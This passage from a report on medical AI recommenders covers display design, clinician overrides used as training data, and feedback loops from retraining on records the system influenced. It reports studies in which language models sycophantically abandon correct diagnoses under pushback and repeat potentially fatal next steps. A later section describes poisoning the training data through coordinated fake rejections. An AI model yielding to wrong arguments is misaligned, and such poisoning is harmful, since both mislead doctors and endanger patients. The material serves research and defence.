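The doctor sees 33 suggestions instead of 100, and 18 of them are correct. But no suggestion appears for the five shared errors, and the doctor may take that as agreement. A green mark makes this worse because it explicitly indicates agreement. At Penda, the raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was green. Penda added the mark because clinicians without it kept waiting in case a warning was still coming.

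Interruptions should be rare enough for doctors to take them seriously. Penda had to relax its red warnings about incomplete patient histories because they appeared too often. Alerts also need to be kept up to date. In RheumNow's *Can EMR treatment suggestions improve decision making*, the behavioural economist Gemma Altinger warns that alerts based on outdated evidence could do more harm than good.

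Before changing the live screen, the invented hospital can run its test with planted errors on two versions of the display. With 120 wrong suggestions for each version, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points in wrong acceptances could be due to chance. The hospital should also compare wrong rejections and the time per case, because a display that makes doctors doubt every suggestion would look good if judged only by wrong acceptances.

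The table summarises the choices. The entries on timing and disagreement are based mostly on reasoning, and the others on the studies above. Reading times assume 250 words a minute and the average length of the explanations in the radiology study.

| Display choice | Error it may reduce | Error it may increase | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doctor's diagnosis | Wrong rejection | Wrong acceptance | Little beyond reading |
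| After the doctor's diagnosis | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection | About 20 seconds to enter a diagnosis (invented) |
| One answer | Confusion between conflicting options | Missing a dangerous alternative | About 15 seconds of reading |
| Several answers | Overlooking a listed disease | Accepting a wrong leader, forgetting unlisted diseases | About 50 seconds of reading |
| Treatments to avoid | Choosing a harmful treatment | Rejecting a good treatment | Not measured separately |
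| Explanation with checkable facts | Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection | Wrong acceptance if the doctor doesn't check | About 45 seconds of reading, plus checking |
| Explanation that only persuades | Wrong rejection | Wrong acceptance | About 45 seconds of reading |
| Traffic light for reliability | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance on a false green, wrong rejection on a false red | A glance, plus any extra checking |
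| Always visible | Missed diagnoses | Wrong acceptance | Consultations 10.7% longer in the simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues |
| Only on disagreement | Dismissal by habit | Shared errors that nobody questions | Entering a diagnosis, then resolving about one case in three (invented) |
| Interrupting pop-up | Overlooked serious warnings | Dismissal by habit, or acceptance to clear the screen | At Penda, visits a median of 3.4 minutes longer in the first study, with no increase in the later trial |
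| Silent until the doctor asks | Dismissal by habit | Missed warnings | None unless the doctor opens it |

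## Using the clinician's objections during the case and as training data

Suppose four doctors at the invented hospital each see the breathless woman's list and decline the suggested scan and anticoagulant. The first has just phoned the hospital that did her hip operation and learned that a scan yesterday showed no clot. The second has listened to her chest and thinks she has pneumonia. The third suspects a clot but has never started an anticoagulant so soon after surgery and wants a specialist to decide. The fourth has eleven patients waiting and plans to order the scan later.

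The software may log all four responses as "rejected". But only the first doctor supplied a fact the system lacked, and only the first two gave a reason to doubt its ranking. Treating the responses alike can do harm during the case, if a language model changes its answer whenever a doctor disagrees, and months later, if developers train the next version on the log.

### Giving a model the doctor's opinion

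In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how a doctor's opinion changes a language model's list of diagnoses. They used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and tested eight models at different reasoning settings, for a total of 21 configurations. Each configuration received the case alone, the case with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, or the case with a flawed version of the expert's input. The expert's list included the correct diagnosis. To make the flawed version, the researchers deleted that diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. They prompted the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

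| Opinion in the prompt | Average change in how often the model's list included the correct diagnosis | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | +20.4 points | +9.2 to +44.2 |
| Flawed | −5.4 points | −29.8 to +0.2 |

The expert's opinion helped all 21 configurations, and the flawed opinion significantly harmed 14. These averages don't show that sharing an opinion is worthwhile. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve by copying it, and Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. A doctor who has already thought of the correct diagnosis also learns little from seeing it on the model's list. Doctors need the model more when they have missed the diagnosis, but sharing their opinion in that situation made many models worse.

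Models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians rated the flawed next steps by the harm they could cause. Of the steps that could cause death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% at least once in 20 runs, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest repeated 11.1%. The percentages suggest there were only 27 such steps, so small differences between models mean little.

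The doctor may not notice this, because the model presents the copied items as its own analysis. In a separate test with opinions written by real clinicians, 8.3% of GPT-4o's lists included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses before the model saw the opinion, and 79.4% did afterwards.

### When the doctor argues back

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer because the user disagrees, is easier to see. Lopez and colleagues tested for it by asking each model to choose a final diagnosis, then arguing for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if it was right.

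| Model | Accepted a correct argument | Accepted a wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct. Which effect matters more depends on who is usually right when doctor and model disagree. In the invented example from the previous section, the recommender alone was right in 18 of 100 cases and the doctor alone in 8. If the doctor objected in all 26 and the recommender changed its answers at GPT-4o's rates, it would gain 8 correct answers and lose about 17. At the rates for GPT-5 with reasoning, it would gain about 2 and lose about 1.

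A user's stated profession also affects how often models give in. In *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), five models with publicly available weights answered 500 consumer-health questions, and a simulated user then contradicted their correct answers with a false claim. The models gave in 9.01% of the time when the user claimed to be a physician and 5.05% of the time when the user was a layperson. These percentages imply an odds ratio of about 1.9. The paper reports a higher ratio, 2.62, because it adjusts for differences between questions and between models.

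Models gave in 6.3% of the time even when their instructions contained the verified answer, compared with 7.8% without it. They were most vulnerable on questions about disease prevalence and who is at risk, which is worrying for a recommender because its probabilities depend on such facts. However, Ping and colleagues did not test clinical decisions, and one of the five models tested also judged all the answers.

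*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) varied the speaker and the argument on 308 exam-style cases. When a clinician disagreed with GPT-4o, the model adopted the clinician's answer 2.0% of the time if the clinician was a medical student and 12.8% of the time if the clinician was a specialist. For Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, the rates were 3.5% and 14.4%. Both models became less accurate when a medical student gave them the right answer.

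A convincing argument changed GPT-4o's answers much more often than a claim of authority did. The model gave up 1.2% of its correct answers when a user merely asserted a wrong one, 3.8% when the user claimed authority, and 31.2% when the user gave a fabricated clinical argument. Valid arguments led it to correct 93.5% of its errors, but it did not reliably reject bad ones.

The effect of an objection varies between studies and models. When Zhu and colleagues repeated an objection for ten turns, GPT-4o changed 22.7% of its correct answers if the user just disagreed and 9.7% if the user claimed to be a physician. Ping and colleagues found that claiming to be a physician had the opposite effect after a single challenge. Lopez and colleagues found that adding reasons to a wrong argument made GPT-5 more likely to accept it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely. A hospital therefore has to test its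 own model using the kinds of objections its doctors usually make.

### Why this agreement is not a second opinion

A second opinion is useful because two people who judge a case separately seldom make the same mistake. In the invented example, the doctor and the recommender independently gave the same diagnosis in 67 of 100 cases, and that diagnosis was right in 62 of them. The table shows how those figures change if the recommender withdraws its answer when the doctor objects.

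| Invented recommender | Cases in which both end up agreeing | Agreed diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | 67 | 93% |
| Gives way in half of disagreements | 84 | 79% |
| Always gives way | 100 | 70% |

In the last row, the AI's agreement adds no evidence that the diagnosis is correct, because the doctor is right 70% of the time with or without it. The doctor may still feel more certain, and a note that "the AI agreed" may also reassure the next doctor.

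The model's reported confidence is little help in spotting its wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases and that confidence in the evidence was high. In high-risk cases, the model's reported confidence then averaged 91.5 out of 100 for wrong answers and 92.0 for correct ones.

### Responding to an objection during the case

The simplest protection is to have the model produce its list before it receives the doctor's opinion. The doctor can still enter a provisional diagnosis first, in a field that the software logs but leaves out of the prompt, so that neither the doctor nor the model influences the other.

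If the doctor then objects, the software should separate new facts from opinions. In the first doctor's case, staff add yesterday's clear scan to the record, and the software runs the case again in a fresh prompt that leaves out the doctor's argument. If pulmonary embolism drops down the list, the scan result is the likely reason. The screen should show the original list beside the new one, along with the added fact.

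An opinion based on an examination is also evidence, but its weight is limited. Suppose doctors at the hospital say "I don't think it's a clot" about 30% of patients who have one and 80% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. The woman's 40% probability of a clot corresponds to odds of 0.667, and multiplying these by 0.375 gives odds of 0.25, or a probability of 20%. A fall to 20% is therefore reasonable, but 4% would be too low. The probability should fall by less if the doctor relied on facts already in the record, and it should not fall further if the doctor repeats the opinion ten times.

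Language models don't do this calculation, but the prompt can make them less deferential. Lopez and colleagues tried adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. Without this statement, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when working alone and 65.1% when given the flawed opinion. Adding the statement closed this gap and kept the benefit of expert opinions. Software could add it automatically. However, the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

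Another method is to run the prompt 20 times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. It also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps that came from experts. Since omissions cause most of the severe errors in this field, the hospital should show the doctor the discarded steps, marked as unconfirmed, instead of deleting them.

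The prompt should also leave out the doctor's rank, hospital and nationality. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o adopted the answers of physicians from a leading academic centre more than twice as often as those from a rural hospital (6.6% versus 2.8%), although the answers were the same. It also followed American physicians more often than Cameroonian ones. Omitting rank loses some information, because specialists are probably right more often in their own field, but the doctor's reasons are better evidence than a title.

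### What an override rate can and cannot show

A systematic review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors override between 46% and 96% of drug alerts, depending on the study. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many irrelevant warnings that they dismiss them by habit. On this view, overrides are a failure, and the way to reduce them is to send fewer and better alerts.

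Singh and colleagues call that interpretation "exactly wrong". They argue that a doctor who rejects a suggestion and does something else has compared two options for a real patient and shown which is better. Developers already train language models on people's choices between two answers. Here an expert makes the choice, and the patient's outcome may later show whether the choice was sound.

Both readings can be true of the same log, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell how many dismissals fit each one. If doctors dismiss 900 of 1,000 alerts but read only 90 of those before dismissing them, the other 810 dismissals aren't evidence about the quality of the advice. Responses that clinicians have thought about can also be wrong. In the later trial of AI Consult, experts thought only a minority of the clinicians' responses to red warnings were justified, so a system that treated them all as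 expert preferences would have learned many mistakes.

A log that records only yes or no loses even more information. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatment for four sepsis patients from past records. For three of the patients, the clinicians also saw a model's advice on fluids and on drugs to raise blood pressure.

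| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never changed their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took up parts of it, or changed the dose or timing |
| Consider | 3 | They followed it fully when unsure and otherwise rejected it |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

The largest group responded in ways that a yes/no log cannot represent. One doctor accepted the advice to give both treatments but wanted to start with fluids and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids didn't work. Another thought the suggested amount of fluid was absurdly small, "like sprinkling water on her". A log might record the second response as a vote against fluids, although the doctor wanted to give more.

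A clinician's agreement can be misleading too. The clinicians' choices fully matched the model's advice about 42% of the time when they saw it and 33% of the time when they didn't, so most of the apparent acceptance was coincidence. Eleven participants wanted to examine the patient further, for instance by raising her legs to see how her circulation responded, which would have given them information the model lacked. The study was small, and Sivaraman and colleagues chose cases where the model departed from common practice, so the sizes of the groups may differ elsewhere.

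### Sorting overrides and weighting them by capability

Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types according to their cause, because each cause calls for a different correction.

| Type | Example from the invented hospital | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The doctor knows of yesterday's clear scan | The patient data that the model receives |
| Judgement | The doctor has the same facts and thinks pneumonia more likely | The ranking |
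| Workflow | The doctor is busy and will order the scan later | Nothing; leave the response out of training |
| Protocol | A radiologist must approve the scan first | The system's information about hospital rules |
| Capability | The doctor has never started the drug after surgery | The help that the doctor gets |

Doctors don't normally label their overrides, so software has to infer the type. It can use what the doctor did instead, the doctor's earlier responses, what colleagues did in similar cases and any reason the doctor selected. Because these clues are ambiguous, the framework assigns each override a probability for every type. For example, if the busy doctor orders the scan an hour later, it becomes much more likely that the original override was a workflow override.

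Developers can then use the informative responses for preference learning. In this method, a program gives each option a value and adjusts the values until they predict people's choices. Singh and colleagues add a weight that depends on the clinician's capability in that field of medicine, κ, which runs from 0 to 1:

probability of preferring the better option = 1 / [1 + exp(−weight × difference in value)]

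The framework makes the weight increase linearly with capability but doesn't specify numbers. As an invented example, suppose the weight is 0.2 + 2κ, where κ is capability, and the difference in value between the two options is 1. A clinician with a capability of 0.9 has a weight of 2.0 and an 88% chance of preferring the better option. With a capability of 0.1, the weight is 0.4 and the chance is 60%. During training, the program infers values from choices, so the first clinician's choice changes the inferred values more.

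### How a sound treatment can disappear from the list

The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Their example is SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce hospital admissions for heart failure. Suppose a system recommends one to 50 primary care clinicians, and 35 refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they don't trust themselves to start it. A program that counts every response equally records 35 votes against the drug and 15 for it, so it rates the advice as poor and stops giving it, although all 50 clinicians may have agreed that the drug was right for the patient.

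With the invented weights, the 35 referrals count for 35 × 0.4 = 14 if those clinicians have a capability of 0.1, and the 15 acceptances count for 15 × 2.0 = 30 if the others have a capability of 0.9. The program now learns that the drug is the better option. This result depends on estimating capability well. If the program estimated the 35 clinicians' capability at 0.4 instead of 0.1, each referral would have a weight of 1.0, and the referrals would outweigh the acceptances by 35 to 30.

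A more basic weakness of the formula is that it treats inexperience as random error, giving even the least capable clinician a better than even chance of choosing the better treatment. Thirty-five people who avoid a drug for the same reason are not making random errors. As the framework also proposes, the system needs to recognise their responses as capability overrides and largely exclude them from the ranking. A button labelled "right treatment, but I want a specialist to start it" would identify these responses more reliably than inference from past behaviour. The software could then help with the difficult step, for example by displaying the kidney results, a starting dose and the date of the next blood test.

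Estimating clinicians' capability is partly circular, because the program rates them as capable if its current values predict their choices well. It could therefore give a low rating to a doctor who correctly disagrees with it. Singh and colleagues propose checking the trained system against patients' outcomes and rejecting it if the treatments it recommends are associated with worse outcomes. This requires careful statistics, because doctors may refer sicker patients, who would do worse under any treatment. Even capable clinicians can share a bad habit, and weighting their choices more heavily would make the system adopt it faster.

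If the system wrongly stops suggesting a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or reject it, so the log contains no sign of the mistake. A low override rate would look like success. The hospital should keep a list of suggestions the system has stopped making, compare it with current guidelines, and test the system on past patients who needed those treatments.

Singh and colleagues also let the value of a treatment depend on how the clinic is paid, because a clinic that earns a fee for each visit profits from a referral, while one that earns more for good results gains from starting the drug at once. Payment helps explain past choices, but a hospital should not let it influence which treatment the screen recommends.

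The framework remains a proposal. Singh and colleagues work for Altitude, which deploys a system of this kind, and most of their figures are illustrative. They say validation is under way but had not reported any results when they published the paper.

### Poisoning the system through responses

Anyone whose responses enter the training data can influence later suggestions, carelessly or deliberately. A careless doctor might click "reject" to clear the screen, pick the first reason on the menu for convenience, or use a computer where a colleague is still logged in. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many cases, but a badly designed menu is worse because it pushes everyone towards the same false reason.

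A deliberate attack could look like ordinary disagreement. For example, a company could pay a few doctors to reject a competitor's drug whenever the program suggests it. The doctors would use their own accounts, and each rejection would be medically plausible. Weighting responses by the clinician's capability makes senior accounts more valuable to an attacker, because one response at a weight of 2.0 counts as much as five at 0.4. If the program measures capability by agreement with its own ranking, an attacker could also raise an account's weight by accepting hundreds of routine suggestions before rejecting the competitor's drug.

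The hospital can limit how much each person contributes to the value of any one treatment. This should work better than a limit on planted training records, because the attacker has to outweigh many colleagues. But the limit would also reduce the influence of the only specialist who regularly treats a rare disease. Staff should therefore also review sudden changes in the responses to a suggestion, and check whether they come from a few accounts, one shift or one department, and whether the patients' records support the reasons given.

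No single response should change the live system. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, warns against updating software from individual corrections that may be wrong. Zhu recommends keeping changes reversible and applying a correction to other cases only if different readers would make it too. The paper is about programs that outline structures in medical images, and Zhu excludes diagnosis from its claims, but the same precautions make sense for a recommender. At the invented hospital, developers could collect responses for three months, train a separate copy on them, and run the usual test cases on that copy before replacing the live version.

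### Whether scoring clinicians is surveillance

To weight responses by capability, the system has to estimate how capable each clinician is. Singh and colleagues propose a supervisor's dashboard, which they present as a training tool, that shows which clinicians have gaps in which fields. A doctor could reasonably call it surveillance. Managers might later use the scores in decisions about pay or dismissal, and a lawyer might request them after a patient is harmed.

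Scoring could also spoil the data. If agreeing with the system raises a doctor's score, scoring creates the same problem as Penda's rankings. The scores may also be unfair, because a doctor who treats unusual patients has more good reasons to override the system than one who sees routine cases.

Patients would be worse off if inexperienced clinicians' objections removed a sound treatment from the list, which is an argument for estimating expertise in some way. But the hospital wouldn't have to score each clinician. It could weight responses by role and years of experience in the field, which Singh and colleagues accept as a minimum measure. Such groups are crude and would give too little weight to a junior doctor who knows a subject well.

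If developers need to link responses from the same clinician, they can use a code and leave the key with someone outside the management line, although in a department with a single night specialist a code will do little to hide who responded. The hospital's written assurance about reasoned rejections should also cover pay and discipline. Doctors should be able to see and correct their own entries, and the hospital should set a date for deleting the link to their names. If entries in the log raise concern that a clinician is endangering patients, the hospital cannot ignore it, but colleagues should review the cases themselves rather than rely on a score. A court may still be able to demand the records, so the hospital should not promise doctors complete confidentiality.

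### The minimum record for each response

The table shows what the invented hospital would record if a doctor accepted the scan but delayed the anticoagulant.

| What to record | Entry for the invented patient | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| System version and everything on the screen | Version 12; clot 40%, pneumonia 35%, heart failure 15%, other 10% | A bad suggestion from a bad display |
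| Patient data available to the model | Vital signs, blood results, surgeon's letter | A missing fact from a difference in judgement |
| Doctor's diagnosis before seeing the list | Pneumonia | Influence from coincidence |
| Response to each suggestion separately | Scan accepted, anticoagulant delayed | Partial acceptance from rejection |
| What the doctor did, with dose and time | Scan at 14:20, anticoagulant at 15:40 | A delay from a refusal |
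| Reason, and the source of any new fact | "Waiting for scan; recent surgery" | The five types of override |
| System's answer before and after an objection | 40% and 40%; no new fact | A justified change from sycophancy |
| Doctor's role and experience in the field | Emergency doctor, 6 years; coded identity | Inexperience from expert disagreement |
| Later outcome and where it came from | Clot confirmed by scan | A good override from a bad one |

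The software can fill in most of this by linking the screen to the orders that follow. The doctor should only have to choose a reason, with one or two clicks. Singh and colleagues consider even ten seconds of form-filling intolerable in a busy clinic. Ten seconds for each of 200 patients would take 33 minutes of the hypothetical department's time each day. The menu needs a "no reason given" option, because a doctor who has to choose a reason may choose a false one.

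Staff should collect outcomes for accepted suggestions as well as rejected ones, because otherwise developers would learn when overrides went wrong but not when acceptances did. The record should also show whether the person who made the final diagnosis had seen the recommender's list, so that developers can look for labels contaminated by its suggestions.

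## Retraining on records that the system has influenced

A recommender's suggestion can contaminate a label by changing the recorded diagnosis, or by changing the treatment and therefore the outcome. Retraining on contaminated labels creates a feedback loop, in which the next version of the recommender learns partly from what the last version displayed.

### When an accepted error becomes the diagnosis

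Suppose a recommender ranks pulmonary embolism first for a man who has pneumonia. The doctor agrees and starts an anticoagulant without ordering a scan. The man also gets antibiotics as a precaution, recovers and goes home with "pulmonary embolism" in his record. At the next retraining, his cough and fever count as signs of an embolism, so the new version gives the next patient with pneumonia a slightly higher probability of having one. A doctor who sees the higher figure is a little more likely to accept the diagnosis.

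Such errors also make the system look better than it is. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have a clot. The recommender flags 180 of the 200, along with 80 patients who have no clot. Doctors accept all 180 correct flags and, without a confirming test, 40 of the 80 wrong ones. They rule out a clot in the other 40. Nobody finds the 20 clots that the recommender missed.

| Measure | Truth | Record |
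|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot | 200 | 220 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260 (69%) | 220 of 260 (85%) |
| Sensitivity | 180 of 200 (90%) | 220 of 220 (100%) |

All 220 recorded clots are in patients whom the recommender flagged, so anyone who calculates its sensitivity from the record will conclude that it misses no clots. Comparing totals won't expose the problem either, because 40 of the record's 60 wrong labels add a clot that wasn't there and 20 omit a real one, which makes the total only 20 too high.

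A new version that reproduced this record exactly would get a perfect score and still be wrong about 60 patients. It would be better than the old version, which was wrong about 100, because the doctors had rejected 40 of its false alarms. Retraining on partly false records can therefore improve a model. The danger is that each version also makes new errors, doctors accept some of them, and the record doesn't show which.

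### When a prediction brings about its own outcome

A pessimistic prediction can come true because doctors acted on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO takes a lot of staff and equipment and can cause serious complications, so the hospital doesn't offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%.

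Developers train the model on patients from 2015 to 2020. For a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, it predicts a 9% chance of survival. Over the next five years, doctors follow a rule to withhold ECMO from such patients, who die. The developers then retrain the model on these deaths, and the predicted chance falls to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital can't find out because none of them receive it. The original prediction would also look fairly well calibrated, since 9% is close to the observed survival rate of 0%.

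A diagnosis recommender can do something similar by discouraging a test. If it displays a 4% probability of a clot and the doctor skips the scan, the record will probably show no clot whether or not the patient had one.

### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe a hypothetical model that warns of septic shock by predicting which ward patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a warning with intravenous fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the record shows a high predicted risk but no event.

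In an invented example, a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of low blood pressure without early treatment, which prevents three quarters of cases. Doctors treat all 100 and only 10 develop low blood pressure, so the model appears to have overstated the risk fourfold. If the developers lower the prediction to 10%, doctors may stop treating such patients early, and about 40 of the next 100 will develop it. A more effective treatment makes the model look less accurate, so a hospital could abandon a warning system that was helping its patients.

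Replacing the old model has the same effect. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains that if an existing score prompts treatment, a new score that replaces it will be miscalibrated. In the example, a new model could correctly estimate these patients' risk at 10%, but that figure depends on the old model's warnings. When the hospital switches the old model off, the risk returns to 40%.

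Treatment can remove the evidence that a patient had a disease on arrival. If a doctor gives antibiotics before taking a blood sample, the laboratory may find no bacteria even though the recommender was right about the infection.

### What simulations show about repeated retraining

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated wrong predictions that come true because clinicians believe them. They used records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. The researchers trained a model to predict death and set its threshold so that it would wrongly predict death for 20% of survivors. Whenever a simulated clinician believed such a prediction, the researchers changed the patient's recorded outcome from survival to death, as if the clinician had given only palliative care.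 They then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

When clinicians believed every prediction, the false-positive rate (the share of survivors whom the model expected to die) kept rising. One reason is that survivors wrongly labelled as deaths no longer counted as false positives when the software reset the threshold. The area under the curve stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only this measure would have missed the problem.

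Scepticism slowed the growth of errors considerably. In one set of simulations, clinicians followed between 50% and 90% of predictions, whatever the model's performance. The clinicians' own error rate mattered much less than the model's. In another set, their trust fell as the model's false-positive rate rose:

share of predictions followed = 1 − previous false-positive rate

If the rate was 30%, for instance, the simulated clinicians followed 70% of predictions. This helped with one type of model but not with another. It also gave the clinicians information that real doctors lack, because the researchers calculated the rate from records that the model had not influenced. A doctor who relied on the record in the earlier table would see a positive predictive value of 85% and have little reason to become more sceptical.

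The simulations also compared a model updated every year with one left unchanged after 1997. The updated model did much better when the labels were clean, but worse when the records contained the false deaths.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, used simulations to look for design choices that limit the damage. In most of the simulations, every false prediction of death became a recorded death. At a false-positive rate of 20%, large neural networks deteriorated faster than a simple model because they had more capacity to learn the false labels. Frequent updates did little additional harm if the researchers kept all the old records, but considerably more if they discarded old records as new ones arrived.

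One comparison supports having clinicians check a model's output. Researchers corrected a random half of the errors made by a model with a 20% false-positive rate. This model deteriorated less than one with a stricter threshold, a 10% false-positive rate and no corrections. The stricter threshold removed only borderline errors, while the random corrections also removed some confident ones. But real doctors don't catch errors at random, and a mistake they share with the model enters the record even if they never see its suggestion.

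These two studies did not cover events that a correct warning prevents. Vaid and colleagues simulated such events in a 2023 study of 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the losses in three scenarios.

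| Simulated scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a death model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney model, then develops a death model | The death model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The ranges are too wide to apply to any one hospital, but the second scenario shows that a new model can inherit the problem from a different one. If doctors use a kidney model's warnings to prevent kidney injury, they also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed, and a new model for predicting death learns from those records. A hospital that buys its first diagnosis recommender should therefore ask which other prediction tools were in use where the training data was collected.

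Existing tools can also distort the evaluation of a new model. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations can give paradoxical results if they ignore the early warning system that staff already use.

### Evidence from a system in use

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. The hospital wanted to know whether retraining the system would be safe. The researchers surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts as they happened and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Their agreement was associated with what they did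 next, such as ordering tests or starting treatment.

That part of the study was observational, but the retraining was simulated. The researchers tried different values for the chance that an alert saves the patient, and the lowest, 10%, best matched what they had seen at the hospital. They concluded that for CHARTwatch, contaminated outcomes would change the area under the curve by less than 2% at each retraining, but these changes would add up. If each retraining lowered the area under the curve by one percentage point, for example, quarterly retraining would lower it by four points a year.

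This result is more reassuring than those of the other simulations and is based on real clinicians' behaviour. It may not apply to a recommender whose advice doctors follow more often or whose treatments work better. The study is a poster about one hospital, and 100 alerts are too few to estimate precisely how often an alert saves a patient.

None of these studies retrained a model that doctors were using and then measured what happened to patients. The developers of Sepsis Watch, another system in real use, had not solved the problem either. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* acknowledges that the software may prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis, and that any retraining will have to account for this. The feedback loops follow from how hospitals create records, but nobody has reliably measured how large they are in ordinary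 care.

A silent trial, in which the software runs on current patients without showing staff its output, cannot answer the question, because hidden suggestions do not influence the record.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it assumes | Main cost | Ethical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm diagnoses independently | The test or reviewer is unaffected by the recommender | Tests and reviewers' time | Some patients have tests they don't need |
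| Mark influenced records | The log shows what each doctor saw | Small if the software already logs responses | Privacy of patients and staff |
| Drop doubtful labels | Developers know which labels are doubtful | Fewer cases to learn from | The model may serve the dropped groups worse |
| Withhold suggestions at random | Doctors don't apply what they learned from other suggestions | Months or years of data collection | Some patients miss useful advice |
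| Model outcomes under each treatment | The record contains the reasons for each treatment | Statisticians and detailed data | A hidden error could misdirect treatment |
| Do not retrain | Patients and medical practice stay much the same | Errors that grow with time | Patients get outdated advice |

Independent confirmation deals most directly with false diagnoses, and the hospital doesn't have to confirm every diagnosis. In the example of 1,000 patients, staff could choose one in four records at random, which gives 65 flagged patients and 185 unflagged ones. On average, they would find 45 clots among the flagged patients and 5 among the unflagged ones. Multiplying by four gives the true figures of 180 and 20. But the estimate for unflagged patients is based on only about five clots, so it could easily be off by 15 in either direction.

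The person who confirms a diagnosis shouldn't see the recommender's list. An override doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because it only shows what a doctor preferred. Scanning all 185 unflagged patients would expose many of them to radiation for little benefit, so for most of them the hospital could review the chart and follow up after three months.

Marking records takes little effort, and most of the other remedies depend on it. According to Mount Sinai, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking patients affected by predictions. In the invented hospital, a yes-or-no mark would be the same on every record because the list appears for every patient. The response log described earlier is more useful because it contains the doctor's diagnosis before and after seeing the list. Adam and colleagues (2022) suggest recording both opinions for a random sample of patients to avoid disrupting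 clinical work. When retraining, developers can then exclude records from patient groups in which the software often changed the doctor's mind. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If they nearly always follow it and the predicted events then become rare, the model may be working well.

Dropping doubtful labels worked surprisingly well in the simulations. In the 2020 study, the best method left out every new record in which the model had predicted death. It worked almost as well as removing exactly the false labels, which only the researchers could identify. More selective methods did worse, including one that removed only the model's lowest-confidence predictions.

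Different feedback loops make different labels doubtful. If doctors accept false diagnoses, the doubtful records are those of flagged patients diagnosed with the disease. If treatment prevents events, the doubtful records are those of flagged patients who stayed well, and Colacci and colleagues found that removing these may help. Removing the records of all flagged patients covers both cases, but would leave the invented hospital with only 740 of its 1,000 new records. None of the 740 includes a diagnosis of a clot, although 20 of those patients had one. The new version could learn about clots only from older records, and its probabilities would be too low unless the developers corrected the base rate.

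Withholding suggestions from a random group provides records that the software has not influenced. Comparing this group with the rest also shows whether the system helps. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that a before-and-after comparison cannot show this reliably because other things change at the same time. Labels from the group without suggestions are still imperfect, since doctors also make mistakes on their own.

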